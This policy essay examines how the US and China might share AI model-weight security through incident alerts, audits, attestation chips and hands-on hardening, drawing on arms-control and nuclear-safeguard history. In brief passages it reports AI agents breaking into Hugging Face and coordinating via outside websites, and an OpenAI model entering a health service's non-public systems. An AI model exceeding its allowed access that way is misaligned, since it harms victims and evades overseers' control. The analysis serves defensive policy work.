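A security manager in Hangzhou doesn't need to know how the agents got in to act on these findings. The manager can check whether agents are able to contact each other through outside websites, and keep logs where agents can't change them. Sharing the findings exposes little, because they describe a failure that OpenAI had strong reasons to fix quickly. Spies would lose little access, although logs that an AI agent can't forge are harder for a human spy to forge too.

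Publication needs no agreement with Beijing, and it also reaches laboratories in every other country. But companies are more likely to publish when they can't keep an incident secret. Hugging Face, an outside victim, was bound to ask questions about the break-in. If a gang copies a laboratory's weights and nobody else notices, the laboratory has much less reason to publish.

### What would the US–China incident channel carry?

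A published investigation can take weeks, but a stolen model can do damage within hours. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up is supposed to be faster. Bessent said on 10 November that it would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents, but nobody has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what a government should do when it receives an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent did not mention the channel in the remarks AsiaOne reported after the Shenzhen summit.

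Even the channel's general purpose is uncertain. In September, Bessent spoke of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November, according to EconoTimes, he described the channel more narrowly, as a way to send alerts about a serious incident involving the sender's own models. For example, a gang's plan to attack American banks with a stolen American model could threaten national security. But if Chinese police learned of the plan, Beijing would have no duty to report it under the November description, because the model isn't Chinese.

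The most detailed public proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They recommend voluntary alerts about sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. Their examples include non-state actors stealing a leading model's weights. They would exclude incidents that a government attributes to the other state, and would not use the channel to exchange intelligence or argue about who was responsible.

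Two incidents from 2026 show that applying Karson and Koh's threshold would still take a lot of judgment. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records, so the incident would probably fall below the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It does not seem to have endangered anyone's life, but if hundreds of agents on American computers had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government. In that case, an early alert could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

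The choice of agencies to run an exchange affects both the expertise available and how much a rival's intelligence services can learn. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department could work with CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, while China's foreign ministry works with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because political crises may disrupt military contacts more easily. But the Cyberspace Administration also helped write the flaw-reporting rule, and officials on each side should expect the other's intelligence services to see whatever they send.

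Companies would have most of the facts about an incident, but they have no announced role. Before the September talks, one of The Jerusalem Post's sources said Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was still missing.

An alert also needs someone on the other side to answer it. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts on existing lines after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice, which is far too long if a gang has just stolen a model. Karson and Koh therefore want the two sides to use the AI channel regularly between emergencies. General lessons and the root causes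 of old incidents would suit these exchanges, because they expose little and give the staff practice.

Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings to agree on definitions and review past incidents in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. A review could reveal more than the original alert, since the other side will want to know how the incident happened. The two governments could limit reviews to root causes and leave out indicators and unrepaired flaws.

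An alert about stolen weights could be very short. Washington might tell Beijing that someone, probably a gang, has stolen a model with strong hacking abilities, and that banks should prepare for attacks. This would reveal that the laboratory's defences failed, that someone noticed, and roughly what the model can do. The alert could leave out how the thief got in, so it need not expose any other laboratory. American spies would lose almost no access to Chinese systems, because the alert wouldn't close any particular way into them.

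The Americans might still hesitate, because they rarely know at first who the thief is. If Chinese intelligence stole the weights and made the theft look like a gang's work, it would learn from the alert that the laboratory had noticed, and it could destroy evidence before investigators found it. The Americans could wait until they were sure, but if the thief was a real gang, it might have attacked several banks by then.

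Even if the thief really is a gang, Chinese intelligence learns from the alert that a copy of a valuable American model is now on computers that are probably much easier to break into than the laboratory's. Washington could reduce this risk by leaving out the model's name and anything that would help Beijing find the gang. But Washington would then be asking China to prepare for attacks without helping it stop the people behind them.

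## Can rivals audit each other's AI security without seeing how it works?

None of the help described so far lets a state check how well its rival guards its models. Washington could publish a standard, teach a course on it and send alerts, and still not know whether a laboratory in Hangzhou closes the accounts of staff who leave. An audit could show this by checking the laboratory against a stated requirement, such as SL3. Each state could then base its own conduct on evidence about the other's. But an auditor who examines a defence closely enough to vouch for it also learns a good deal about how to get round it.

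### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Arms control has the same problem. States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

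For a deal to work, inspections must therefore detect violations reliably enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. They must also reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

The first requirement can be written as a formula. Let *τ* be the chance that inspectors detect an attempt to build a banned weapon, *λ* the chance that the attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from success compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of trying. Let *S* be the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a state complies if

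[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. In the model, a cheat loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and the inspectors notice. With invented values of 0.2 for *λ*, 10 for *G*, 0.4 for *k* and 4 for *S*, inspectors need a 25% chance of detecting an attempt. If the gain rises to 14, they need a 50% chance. If any inspection with more than a 40% chance would reveal too much about the host's other defences, the two states can make a deal when the gain is 10. They can't when it is 14, because any inspection thorough enough would reveal too much.

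Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

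The United States and the Soviet Union reached a compromise on inspections in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites and replaced them with a narrower plan. This plan included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

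Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control, and Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases. But officials certainly knew about the trade-off. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

Auditing the security of model weights is easier than auditing missiles in one respect and harder in another. A laboratory wants to keep thieves out anyway, so it has less reason to cheat than a state that wants a banned weapon. It may skimp, because security costs money and slows research, but an auditor doesn't have to be nearly certain of catching it. Avoiding the exposure of secrets is harder. At the missile factory, the secrets were separate from what the treaty limited, so a well-designed sensor could avoid them. In a security audit, the auditor has to check the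 same defences that the laboratory has to hide.

The rival can also exploit an audit without ending the deal. In the model, a state that uses what its inspectors learned does so openly, by going to war or building weapons, but a spy who uses an audit to steal weights may go undetected. The laboratory should therefore assume that the rival's hackers will learn everything the rival's auditors see.

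### What would an auditor see in a data centre?

Suppose an auditor must check whether a data centre in Oregon protects its model weights at SL3. The auditor could use evidence from the site, documents and tests.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What it would give a spy |
|---|---|---|
| A walk through the building | The locks, cameras and guards are really there | Blind spots, guard routines and makes of equipment |
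| Network plans and supplier contracts | Few machines can reach the weights | Which machine or supplier to attack first |
| The list of people with access | Only staff who need the weights can copy them | Whom to recruit |
| Logs and alarm settings | The laboratory notices suspicious copying | How much a thief can copy unnoticed |
| A test break-in | The defences stop a skilled attacker | A working way in, if the test succeeds |

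The most convincing evidence of a laboratory's security also tends to be the most useful to a thief. A written policy reveals very little, but a laboratory can ignore its own policy. A test break-in is much more convincing, but its report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Auditors can reduce the danger by leaving such findings at the laboratory and reporting a result only after the repairs.

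### Letting the rival's inspectors in

Chinese inspectors in the Oregon data centre would see nearly everything in the table, so Beijing would have good reason to believe the result. But the same information would be very useful to China's hackers. Neither government is likely to allow such inspections at a site that holds its best models.

Inspectors could bring less of their own equipment, or none. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed state may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may supply an aircraft itself. An AI laboratory could likewise lend inspectors its own laptops. It would then know that the laptops contained no hidden transmitter, but the inspectors could not be sure that the information on them was accurate.

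A closer equivalent to the missile sensor would be a meter on the data centre's outgoing connection. It could show a green light as long as data left more slowly than an agreed limit, and reveal nothing about the data. Both sides could build the meter together and take apart spare copies chosen at random. But it would detect only thefts over that connection, not an engineer carrying the weights out on a disk.

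### Reading source code in a locked room

Inspectors can examine the software that protects a data centre without entering the building. In 2016 the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a Russian testing company, Echelon, read the source code of ArcSight, a program that collects records from across a network and alerts analysts to possible attacks. Russia required the review before its public sector could buy ArcSight, partly to check for spying tools planted by American intelligence. The Pentagon used the same program to guard its networks, including one that carried classified information.

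Fortune's *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), a Reuters report, describes how Echelon's staff reviewed the code under close supervision at an HPE research centre outside Russia and took none of it away. HPE said these precautions ensured that the review did not compromise its products. But a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying the code, and Echelon's directors had written that they found vulnerabilities in half the software they examined. Echelon was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB, one of Russia's spy agencies.

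Echelon's president said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. The defence agency that commissioned the review said laboratories informed the developer first, but didn't mention permission. HPE said the review found no backdoors, which leaves open whether it found ordinary mistakes.

Six former American intelligence officials, along with former ArcSight employees and independent experts, thought the review could help Moscow find weaknesses. An attacker who knew of one might stop ArcSight from noticing an intrusion. Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that the attacker would first have to get past firewalls and other defences. Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of any hacking that the review had made possible, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competent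 spy would have tried to hide it.

HPE accepted a risk that fell largely on its customers. The Pentagon's network agency said HPE had not told it about the review, and the agency's contracts did not require suppliers to disclose such reviews. An AI laboratory that opened its security software to a rival's auditors could likewise put every other organisation that uses the software at risk without its knowledge. Some suppliers refuse such reviews. According to Fortune (2017), Symantec stopped accepting government-mandated code reviews in early 2016 because it feared for the security of its products, and McAfee later made a similar decision.

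Inspection in a locked room is also less safe than in 2016 if the visitors are allowed to use AI. A model that finds flaws by itself could read in an afternoon what would take a human team months. The host could ban such tools, but the audit would then be shallower.

### What did Britain's Huawei centre find?

Britain has had much longer access to a Chinese company's code. Huawei, which makes equipment for telephone networks, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury in November 2010 to address British worries about its products. Huawei owns the centre, but its roughly 40 staff need the same clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decides which products they examine.

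Both sides had to trust the centre's building. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, British officials approved its security, and Huawei's headquarters approved it for storing all of the company's source code. The oversight board has a British chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checks every year that the centre can work independently of headquarters, but as the board's 2021 report explains, these checks don't cover the quality of the technical work.

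In 2018 the staff examined 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telephone companies. Some were elementary, such as unchanged factory passwords. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The audit was good at finding weaknesses that any attacker could use, but less able to settle whether Huawei's products contained deliberate flaws, because a careful saboteur would make them look like mistakes.

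The staff even had trouble confirming that they were reading the right code. People write source code, which a computer turns into the files that a machine runs. To check that the source they had read matched the files in British networks, the staff had to build the files again from that source and compare them with the ones in use. Huawei's methods were so disorderly that in 2018 the staff could not do this on any useful scale. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report, after nine years of work, the centre had matched eight product builds, and the board still offered only "limited assurance" about the risks.

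Huawei exposed a lot in return. The centre normally reports each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. When a flaw is of national significance, however, it may delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain can protect itself first, as it did once in 2019. For a while, the NCSC, which is part of the spy agency GCHQ, knew more than Huawei about a weakness in Huawei's products. The board's reports don't suggest that GCHQ exploited it. Britain takes a risk too, because Chinese rules may require Huawei to tell the Chinese government within 48 hours about a flaw reported to its headquarters.

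Huawei later offered less to other countries. Its laboratories in Germany and Belgium admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies, Fortune (2019) reported.

Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted British customers. An American or Chinese laboratory that keeps its weights at home has no comparable sales at stake, so it would need another reason to admit a rival's auditors. Ten years of audits also did not protect Huawei's British business from the effects of American sanctions, which forced the company to replace parts in its products. The NCSC at first thought that it and the centre could manage the changes, but after tighter sanctions in May 2020 it doubted that the two could still vouch for some new products. The British government then decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

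### Confidential reviews by the IAEA

A team from several countries, working for a body that neither rival controls, can review security and report the details only to the host. The IAEA has done this for nuclear sites since 1996. IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* reports 100 missions to 60 countries by September 2023. A computer security module, added in 2012, covers topics such as access controls and the layout of a site's networks.

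The host controls most of what the team sees. It requests the mission, chooses which parts of its security to submit for review and confirms the team's members. The experts usually stay for about two weeks, visiting facilities and talking to officials. The public gets a press release, while the host receives a confidential report about two months later, with recommendations it may ignore.

The United States and China have both taken part. An eight-member team reviewed China's nuclear security in September 2017 and visited the Fangjiashan power plant (IAEA, 2017). Joseph Sandoval of Sandia led the team, according to World Nuclear News' *China committed to nuclear security, says IAEA*. China thus let an employee of an American weapons laboratory examine how it guards a civilian reactor. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the IAEA gave no details of the team's recommendations.

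The United States hosted its first mission in 2013, when a Canadian-led team of nine experts from eight countries reviewed security at civil nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2013). The Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency invited a second mission, which took place in February and March 2024 and included a research reactor at Sandia (IAEA, 2024). The experts on that mission came from nine countries, according to Sandia Lab News.

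These missions show that rivals will accept outside reviews of security and that the reviews can stay confidential for decades, but not that one rival can use them to check on the other. Washington learned from the 2017 press release that China had good practices and room for improvement, which is true of almost any country. A host can also keep the team away from its worst site. The missions satisfy Coe and Vaynman's requirement of security much better than their requirement of transparency.

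The missions are still a good way to turn site-specific knowledge into generic knowledge. If the host agrees, the IAEA adds good practices from a mission to a database open only to government-designated officials. The database held more than 500 entries by May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). The IAEA has published 100 of them after removing sensitive details about the hosts. One is to disable the passes of staff who are on sick leave, on a long trip or no longer under contract. Readers can't tell which country this advice came from, and AI laboratories could use it too.

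An international team carries some risk because its members go home knowing what they saw. Coe and Vaynman also warn that a state may infiltrate a neutral inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. The host can reject members, but this helps only against known intelligence officers.

### National auditors who exchange only results

Two rivals could also keep each other's people out of their sites. They would agree on a published standard and a list of sites to audit. Each would license auditors from its own country, who could see everything but whose full reports would stay in that country. Once a year, the other government would receive a single sentence stating that every listed site had met the standard on a given date.

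The statement that a laboratory has passed tells a spy hardly anything, but a change in its status might. If a laboratory passes for three years and then drops off the list, hackers know that it has a problem. Reporting on all of a country's laboratories together would hide which one had failed. A scorecard with a pass or fail for each of RAND's 38 ways to steal model weights would be much worse, because a spy could treat the fails as a list of routes to try.

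The exchange itself doesn't cut off spies' access to a laboratory, but the audits behind it might. A Chinese auditor reading the logs in Hangzhou could discover American hackers, and to pass the audit, the laboratory may have to repair flaws the hackers were using. American spies would lose less access if the audits required SL3 than if they required SL5.

Some AI developers already pay for outside audits. Gekker and colleagues note that Irregular sells security assessments and audits to leading laboratories. Such audits could eventually supply results for an exchange, but only if the companies and their auditors designed them for that purpose. Beijing could make little use of a statement that a company had passed a general audit of its internal controls. It would need a separate result on the protection of weights, judged by the same standard for every company. If auditors checked each company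 against its own safety framework, a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. The result would also have to state the date and the kinds of site covered, and the contract would have to let the auditor share it with a foreign government.

The methods are not ready either. Gekker and colleagues rank developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in AI security. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which could profit from the recommendation. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

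China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme already sorts computer systems by importance and requires operators of the more important ones to hire approved assessors. The two governments could ask each country's assessors to add the same short list of checks on model weights to their existing work.

### Why would a rival believe a national auditor?

Americans would object that a Chinese auditor works under Chinese law and can't easily fail a laboratory that Beijing wants to pass. Chinese officials could reply that American auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit.

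A biased auditor can still provide some evidence. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory meets the standard, and that the auditor would pass 95% of laboratories that meet it and 40% of those that don't. After a pass, Washington should raise its estimate to about 70%, since 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.2) is 0.70. If the auditor would pass every laboratory regardless, a pass provides no evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%. The exchange is useful only if both sides believe that auditors sometimes fail a laboratory.

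The rivals could strengthen that belief by testing the auditors in an imitation laboratory, like the one described earlier for the training course, with 20 weaknesses hidden in it. Observers from both countries would watch each team of auditors look for them. A team that found 18 would have shown competence, although it might still lie about a real laboratory.

Letting the rival choose which sites the national auditors visit would make lying harder to organise. If two of ten numbered sites are insecure and the rival picks three at random, the auditors have a 53% chance of visiting at least one of the insecure ones. The rival never learns where the sites are, but it has to believe that the list of ten is complete.

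Intelligence services could provide a further check, since both sides expect to go on spying. Coe and Vaynman find that states can agree on limits without inspections when each can monitor the other well enough on its own. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way, because spies and newspapers soon noticed a new battleship. If American hackers are inside a rival's laboratory that has just passed an audit, they can see whether old accounts are still open. Washington could not complain without revealing its access, but it would know how far to trust the next certificate. A security standard that kept out criminal gangs would preserve this check as long as it left spies some access.

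### Can chips vouch for a laboratory?

Attestation could replace some of the trust in people with trust in hardware. A suitable chip contains a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. Someone elsewhere can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved program. That program might keep the model's weights encrypted in memory and block their export unless two people approve.

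The rival would receive only a signature and a fingerprint. But to know what the fingerprint stands for, somebody has to read the program and build it again, a step that gave the Huawei centre a lot of trouble. The best solution is probably a small guard program that both sides publish and that stays safe when attackers know how it works. The rest of the laboratory's software could remain secret.

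Cryptography can extend this to records. A laboratory could publish a fingerprint of its access log every night, so that it couldn't rewrite the log later without detection. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, to show, for example, that every recorded copy of the weights had two approvals. But the proof covers only what the laboratory put into the log, so it wouldn't detect an engineer who copied the weights without making an entry.

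Major chip makers already sell processors with attestation, but in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat it. In October, a group that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. With such keys they could forge signed statements and also bypass the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

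This is worse for rivals than for ordinary users of the technology. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company worries mostly about remote hackers. In an exchange between Washington and Beijing, the party whose honesty is in question has physical access to the machine and a state's resources for forgery.

Choosing a chip that both sides trust is also a problem. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold to China, and Nvidia denied there were any. American officials would be just as wary of a signature from a Huawei chip. Each side could require signatures from two chips of different origin, but nobody has built such a system for a large AI cluster.

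Researchers are now trying to close some of these gaps. Gekker and colleagues rank hardware that protects weights in use fourth among their priorities, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights eighth. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods are among the safer subjects for rivals to study together. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

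Even perfect chips would attest only to the machines that contain them. They could not detect a second copy of the weights hidden on a disk, guards asleep on duty, or a gang's bribery of both people who approve copies. A national auditor would still have to search the site and question the staff. Chips could help most between the auditor's visits, by showing that the machines that passed in March were still running the same guard program in November.

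## What does hands-on hardening of a rival's systems expose?

A helper who hardens a laboratory's defences has to change a working system without breaking it, while an auditor only has to judge the defences. Suppose a Chinese laboratory invites American engineers to Hangzhou to stop gangs from stealing its model weights. The engineers can't safely close an old account until they know which overnight jobs run under it, or cut a connection until they know what passes over it. After a few weeks they would have an accurate map of the site and a list of its unrepaired weaknesses.

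The laboratory also has to worry that the visiting engineers will leave flaws in its systems. The Russian reviewers who read ArcSight's source code could at most remember a flaw in it, but someone who installs software can add one. The laboratory could check every change, but its own staff probably know less than the visitors, since it asked for their help.

Good repairs may also hurt the Americans by closing a way in that their spies were using. The engineers could leave that flaw open on purpose, but a criminal gang might find it, and if the Chinese found it they would probably never trust American repairs again. The engineers would also show the laboratory's staff, and therefore Chinese intelligence, what kinds of flaws they can find and how quickly.

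Hands-on hardening therefore involves the most exposure of the five forms of help, and usually the greatest loss of access. The best evidence on whether rivals will accept both comes from nuclear weapons.

### Ding's theory of complex safeguards

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear rivals protect their weapons but turned others down. He argues that the answer depends partly on how complex the safeguard is. An engineer who hears about a simple safeguard can build it without further help, as Soviet engineers could after the Americans publicised the coded lock in 1961–63. Complex safeguards are harder to pass on.

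Hands-on hardening exposes tacit knowledge, among other things. A drawing of a modern permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, doesn't show which early designs failed or how a designer judges that a thief can't bypass the lock. Engineers learn such things by working with people who already know them.

The other reason is that a complex safeguard is closely integrated with the system it protects. A modern PAL sits deep inside the warhead and interrupts the sequence that fires it. To fit one, the helper needs to know how the recipient's warhead works. The recipient can also learn something about the helper's warheads by asking why the PAL is placed where it is.

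Ding concludes that rivals can share simple safeguards even when they barely speak, but can share complex ones only if their technical experts have already built trust by working together. These experts know which questions they can ask without alarming the other side. The table sorts his cases by how complex the safeguard was and whether the experts had built that trust, and adds some simpler help given to Pakistan and Russia.

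| | Experts had little experience of working together | Experts had worked together closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple safeguard** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: the Americans shared the idea of the coded lock. Pakistan after 2001: they supplied fences, sensors and detectors | Russia from the 1990s: they supplied alarmed fences and armoured blankets |
| **Complex safeguard** | China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001: no American PALs | Russia: the two sides worked together on TOBOS, a system for monitoring warheads |

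Ding drew on archives and 20 interviews, a good way to find out why officials hesitated, since much of their reasoning never appeared in public documents. But people who worked on technical programmes may remember technical obstacles better than political ones. The United States was also the helper in every case, and a handful of cases can't show how often the theory would hold for other countries.

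### Why China and Pakistan didn't get American locks

China first asked for help with PALs well before the 1990s. Chinese specialists raised the subject with Harold Agnew when he visited their nuclear test site in 1982, and he took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

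The subject came up again in the 1990s, with the same result. When Hecker visited China's weapons academy in October 1994, his hosts were particularly interested in the safety and security of the weapons themselves. He recommended weapons safety to Washington as one of four areas for cooperation, but the State Department limited the new lab-to-lab programme to nonproliferation and protecting nuclear material.

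Hecker and his colleagues hoped the permitted projects would create enough trust to discuss weapons later. In Ding's terms, they were trying to move China from the left side of the table to the right. The Cox report ended the programme after only a few years.

The Chinese had already revealed by asking for locks that they lacked good ones or were unhappy with those they had. The refusal may also have achieved little. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues suggested that China might by then have obtained help with PALs from Russia. If this informed guess was right, the United States protected its own designs but gave up any influence over the Chinese ones.

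After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon, so it offered to help Pakistan, nominally a partner rather than a rival, with security. According to Ding, it spent about $100 million on equipment that included fences, sensors and detectors. Pakistani soldiers could install fences and use radiation detectors without showing Americans the warheads or explaining how they worked.

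PALs were different because American designers would have needed details of Pakistan's weapons that Pakistan did not want to give them. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a kill switch, a hidden feature that would let Washington disable the weapons. Because Pakistan relies on those weapons to deter India, a lock that might disable them on American orders could look more dangerous than no lock.

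Inspection couldn't easily have settled this fear. The best PALs disable the weapon if someone tampers with them, so a recipient can't safely take one apart and has to trust its maker. A maker that lets the recipient study the device risks revealing how to defeat the locks on its own weapons.

AI developers would meet the same problem with a tamper-proof module for storing model weights. The module is useful because even someone holding it can't read its contents. If an American company sold one to a Chinese laboratory, the buyer would want to open it to check for a backdoor, and the seller would prefer to hide its workings from Chinese intelligence. China's complaint to Nvidia in 2025 about alleged backdoors suggests that a seller's denial would not reassure the buyer.

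### How Russia accepted American help

Russian weapons scientists worked with Americans on protective containers before they moved on to more sensitive subjects. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) gathers the recollections of people on both sides. In 1992, Sandia started designing containers to protect the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian warheads in an accident. The subject was unclassified, and each side could test a container by dropping or burning it.

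Even making containers for Russian plutonium cores revealed something about them. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project at Sandia, recalled "delicate issues" that included the cores' size and how much heat they gave off. The Americans needed this information to make containers that fitted and stayed cool, but an intelligence analyst would also want it, because size and heat are clues to how much plutonium a core contains and what kind.

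Rady Ilkaev, who led the Russian side of the container work, said the task was to choose subjects that would be useful without touching sensitive research. He also said success with the containers showed the two sides could work together in other areas. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian specialists. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, thought there would be suspicion unless both sides benefited.

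TOBOS, a more ambitious project, was a system for monitoring Russian warheads. The Russians built it themselves, which kept American electronics away from the weapons. The two sides also kept its codes and performance data out of the exchange. The Americans therefore couldn't use the codes to forge a signal indicating that a warhead was safely in place, or use the performance data to work out which movements the sensors tended to miss.

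When the Americans couldn't explain how their own safeguards worked, they used what Ding calls "negative guidance". The Russians described their plans, and the American experts warned them if an approach would not work, without saying what the United States did instead. The Russians could then avoid mistakes the Americans had already made or foreseen.

Negative guidance reverses the usual flow of information, because the recipient has to show its plan while the helper gives little more than a yes or no. But each answer can halve the number of possible designs, so in principle ten answers could pick out a single design from 1,024. Negative guidance works best if the helper limits the number of questions and the recipient has a real plan instead of a list of guesses.

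In 1999 Sandia and VNIIA, a Moscow institute, opened a facility for testing monitoring equipment without going near a warhead. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the site, an unclassified mock-up of a Russian military storage building. In the main test, a truck delivered a container to the first room, where a crane unloaded it. In the second room, staff checked the container, attached a monitoring device and added it to the inventory. They then moved it to a vault, where the device sent regular reports to a control room in the building and to another site 15 kilometres away.

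American engineers could watch this sequence and suggest improvements to the equipment. Russian officers could judge whether the equipment would get in the way of their work. To be useful, the imitation had to reveal roughly what happens in a Russian store, but it did not reveal where any real store was, how many warheads it held or how its guards responded to an alarm.

The Russian defence ministry's centre at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, did a similar job for fences and alarms. USIS Washington File's *Joint U.S.-Russia Nuclear Security Training Center Opens* (1999) reports that the centre tested equipment before it went to warhead storage sites and trained Russian guards to use it. The United States also gave Russia a very simple safeguard, 3,020 armoured blankets to protect warheads during transport.

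### Did law, politics or the Soviet collapse matter more?

There are simpler explanations than Ding's, and the legal one is the weakest for China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states it recognises, including the United States, to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help any other country make or acquire them. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, is one of the recognised states, so the ban on help does not cover it. A lock that the Chinese installed themselves, and whose codes they held, would not have given them a weapon, or control over one, that they did not already have.

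The law better explains the case of Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. An official could reasonably have worried that improving a Pakistani warhead counted as forbidden help. But the law can't explain why the Americans worked with Russia on warhead monitoring while they refused China, since both countries have the same status under the treaty.

Political relations don't explain the results very well either. The Americans told the Soviet Union about coded locks (PALs) around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, but failed to agree on them with Pakistan when they needed its help against al-Qaeda. But politics did affect whether experts could build trust. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Officials therefore kept American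 and Chinese weapons scientists away from the subjects on which they might have learned to trust each other. Ding's explanation and the political one overlap in the Chinese case, so we can't use it to separate them.

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It made the Americans unusually afraid of losing track of Russian weapons and left Russian laboratories short of money. From 1992 to 2003, Congress authorised $6.4 billion for programmes to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. China had no comparable crisis in the 1990s. Perhaps American fear and Russian poverty led the two countries to cooperate, and the growing trust between their engineers mattered less than the engineers think.

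Comparing sites within Russia holds the national crisis constant. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted the buildings where the Department of Energy had finished improving the protection of nuclear material. The department had finished 85 of 110 buildings (77%) at civilian and naval fuel sites, but 14 of 133 (11%) in the nuclear weapons complex, which held most of the material. Russia would not let the Americans visit or start work at nearly three quarters of the buildings in the complex.

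The Americans said they had to enter a building to design improvements for it. The Russians wanted the money but often refused to let the Americans in. The improvements were mostly fences, cameras, alarms and entry controls, so the need to pass on tacit knowledge can't have been the main obstacle. This supports the second half of Ding's theory more than the first. Even a simple safeguard is hard to share if the helper has to see a secret site to install it.

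The Russian Navy is an exception. It asked the Department of Energy for help with its warheads in 1998, and by 2003 the department had helped secure 33 of the 36 naval sites in its plan. Some of these sites supported deployed weapons, so they were at least as sensitive as many of the closed buildings. Evidently, a part of the Russian state that wanted help could overcome the obstacles. The Navy may have felt safer because it could use domestic equipment. Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin write in *The Kola Training and Technical Center of the Russian Navy* that all the equipment in the protection systems at the Navy's special facilities was Russian.

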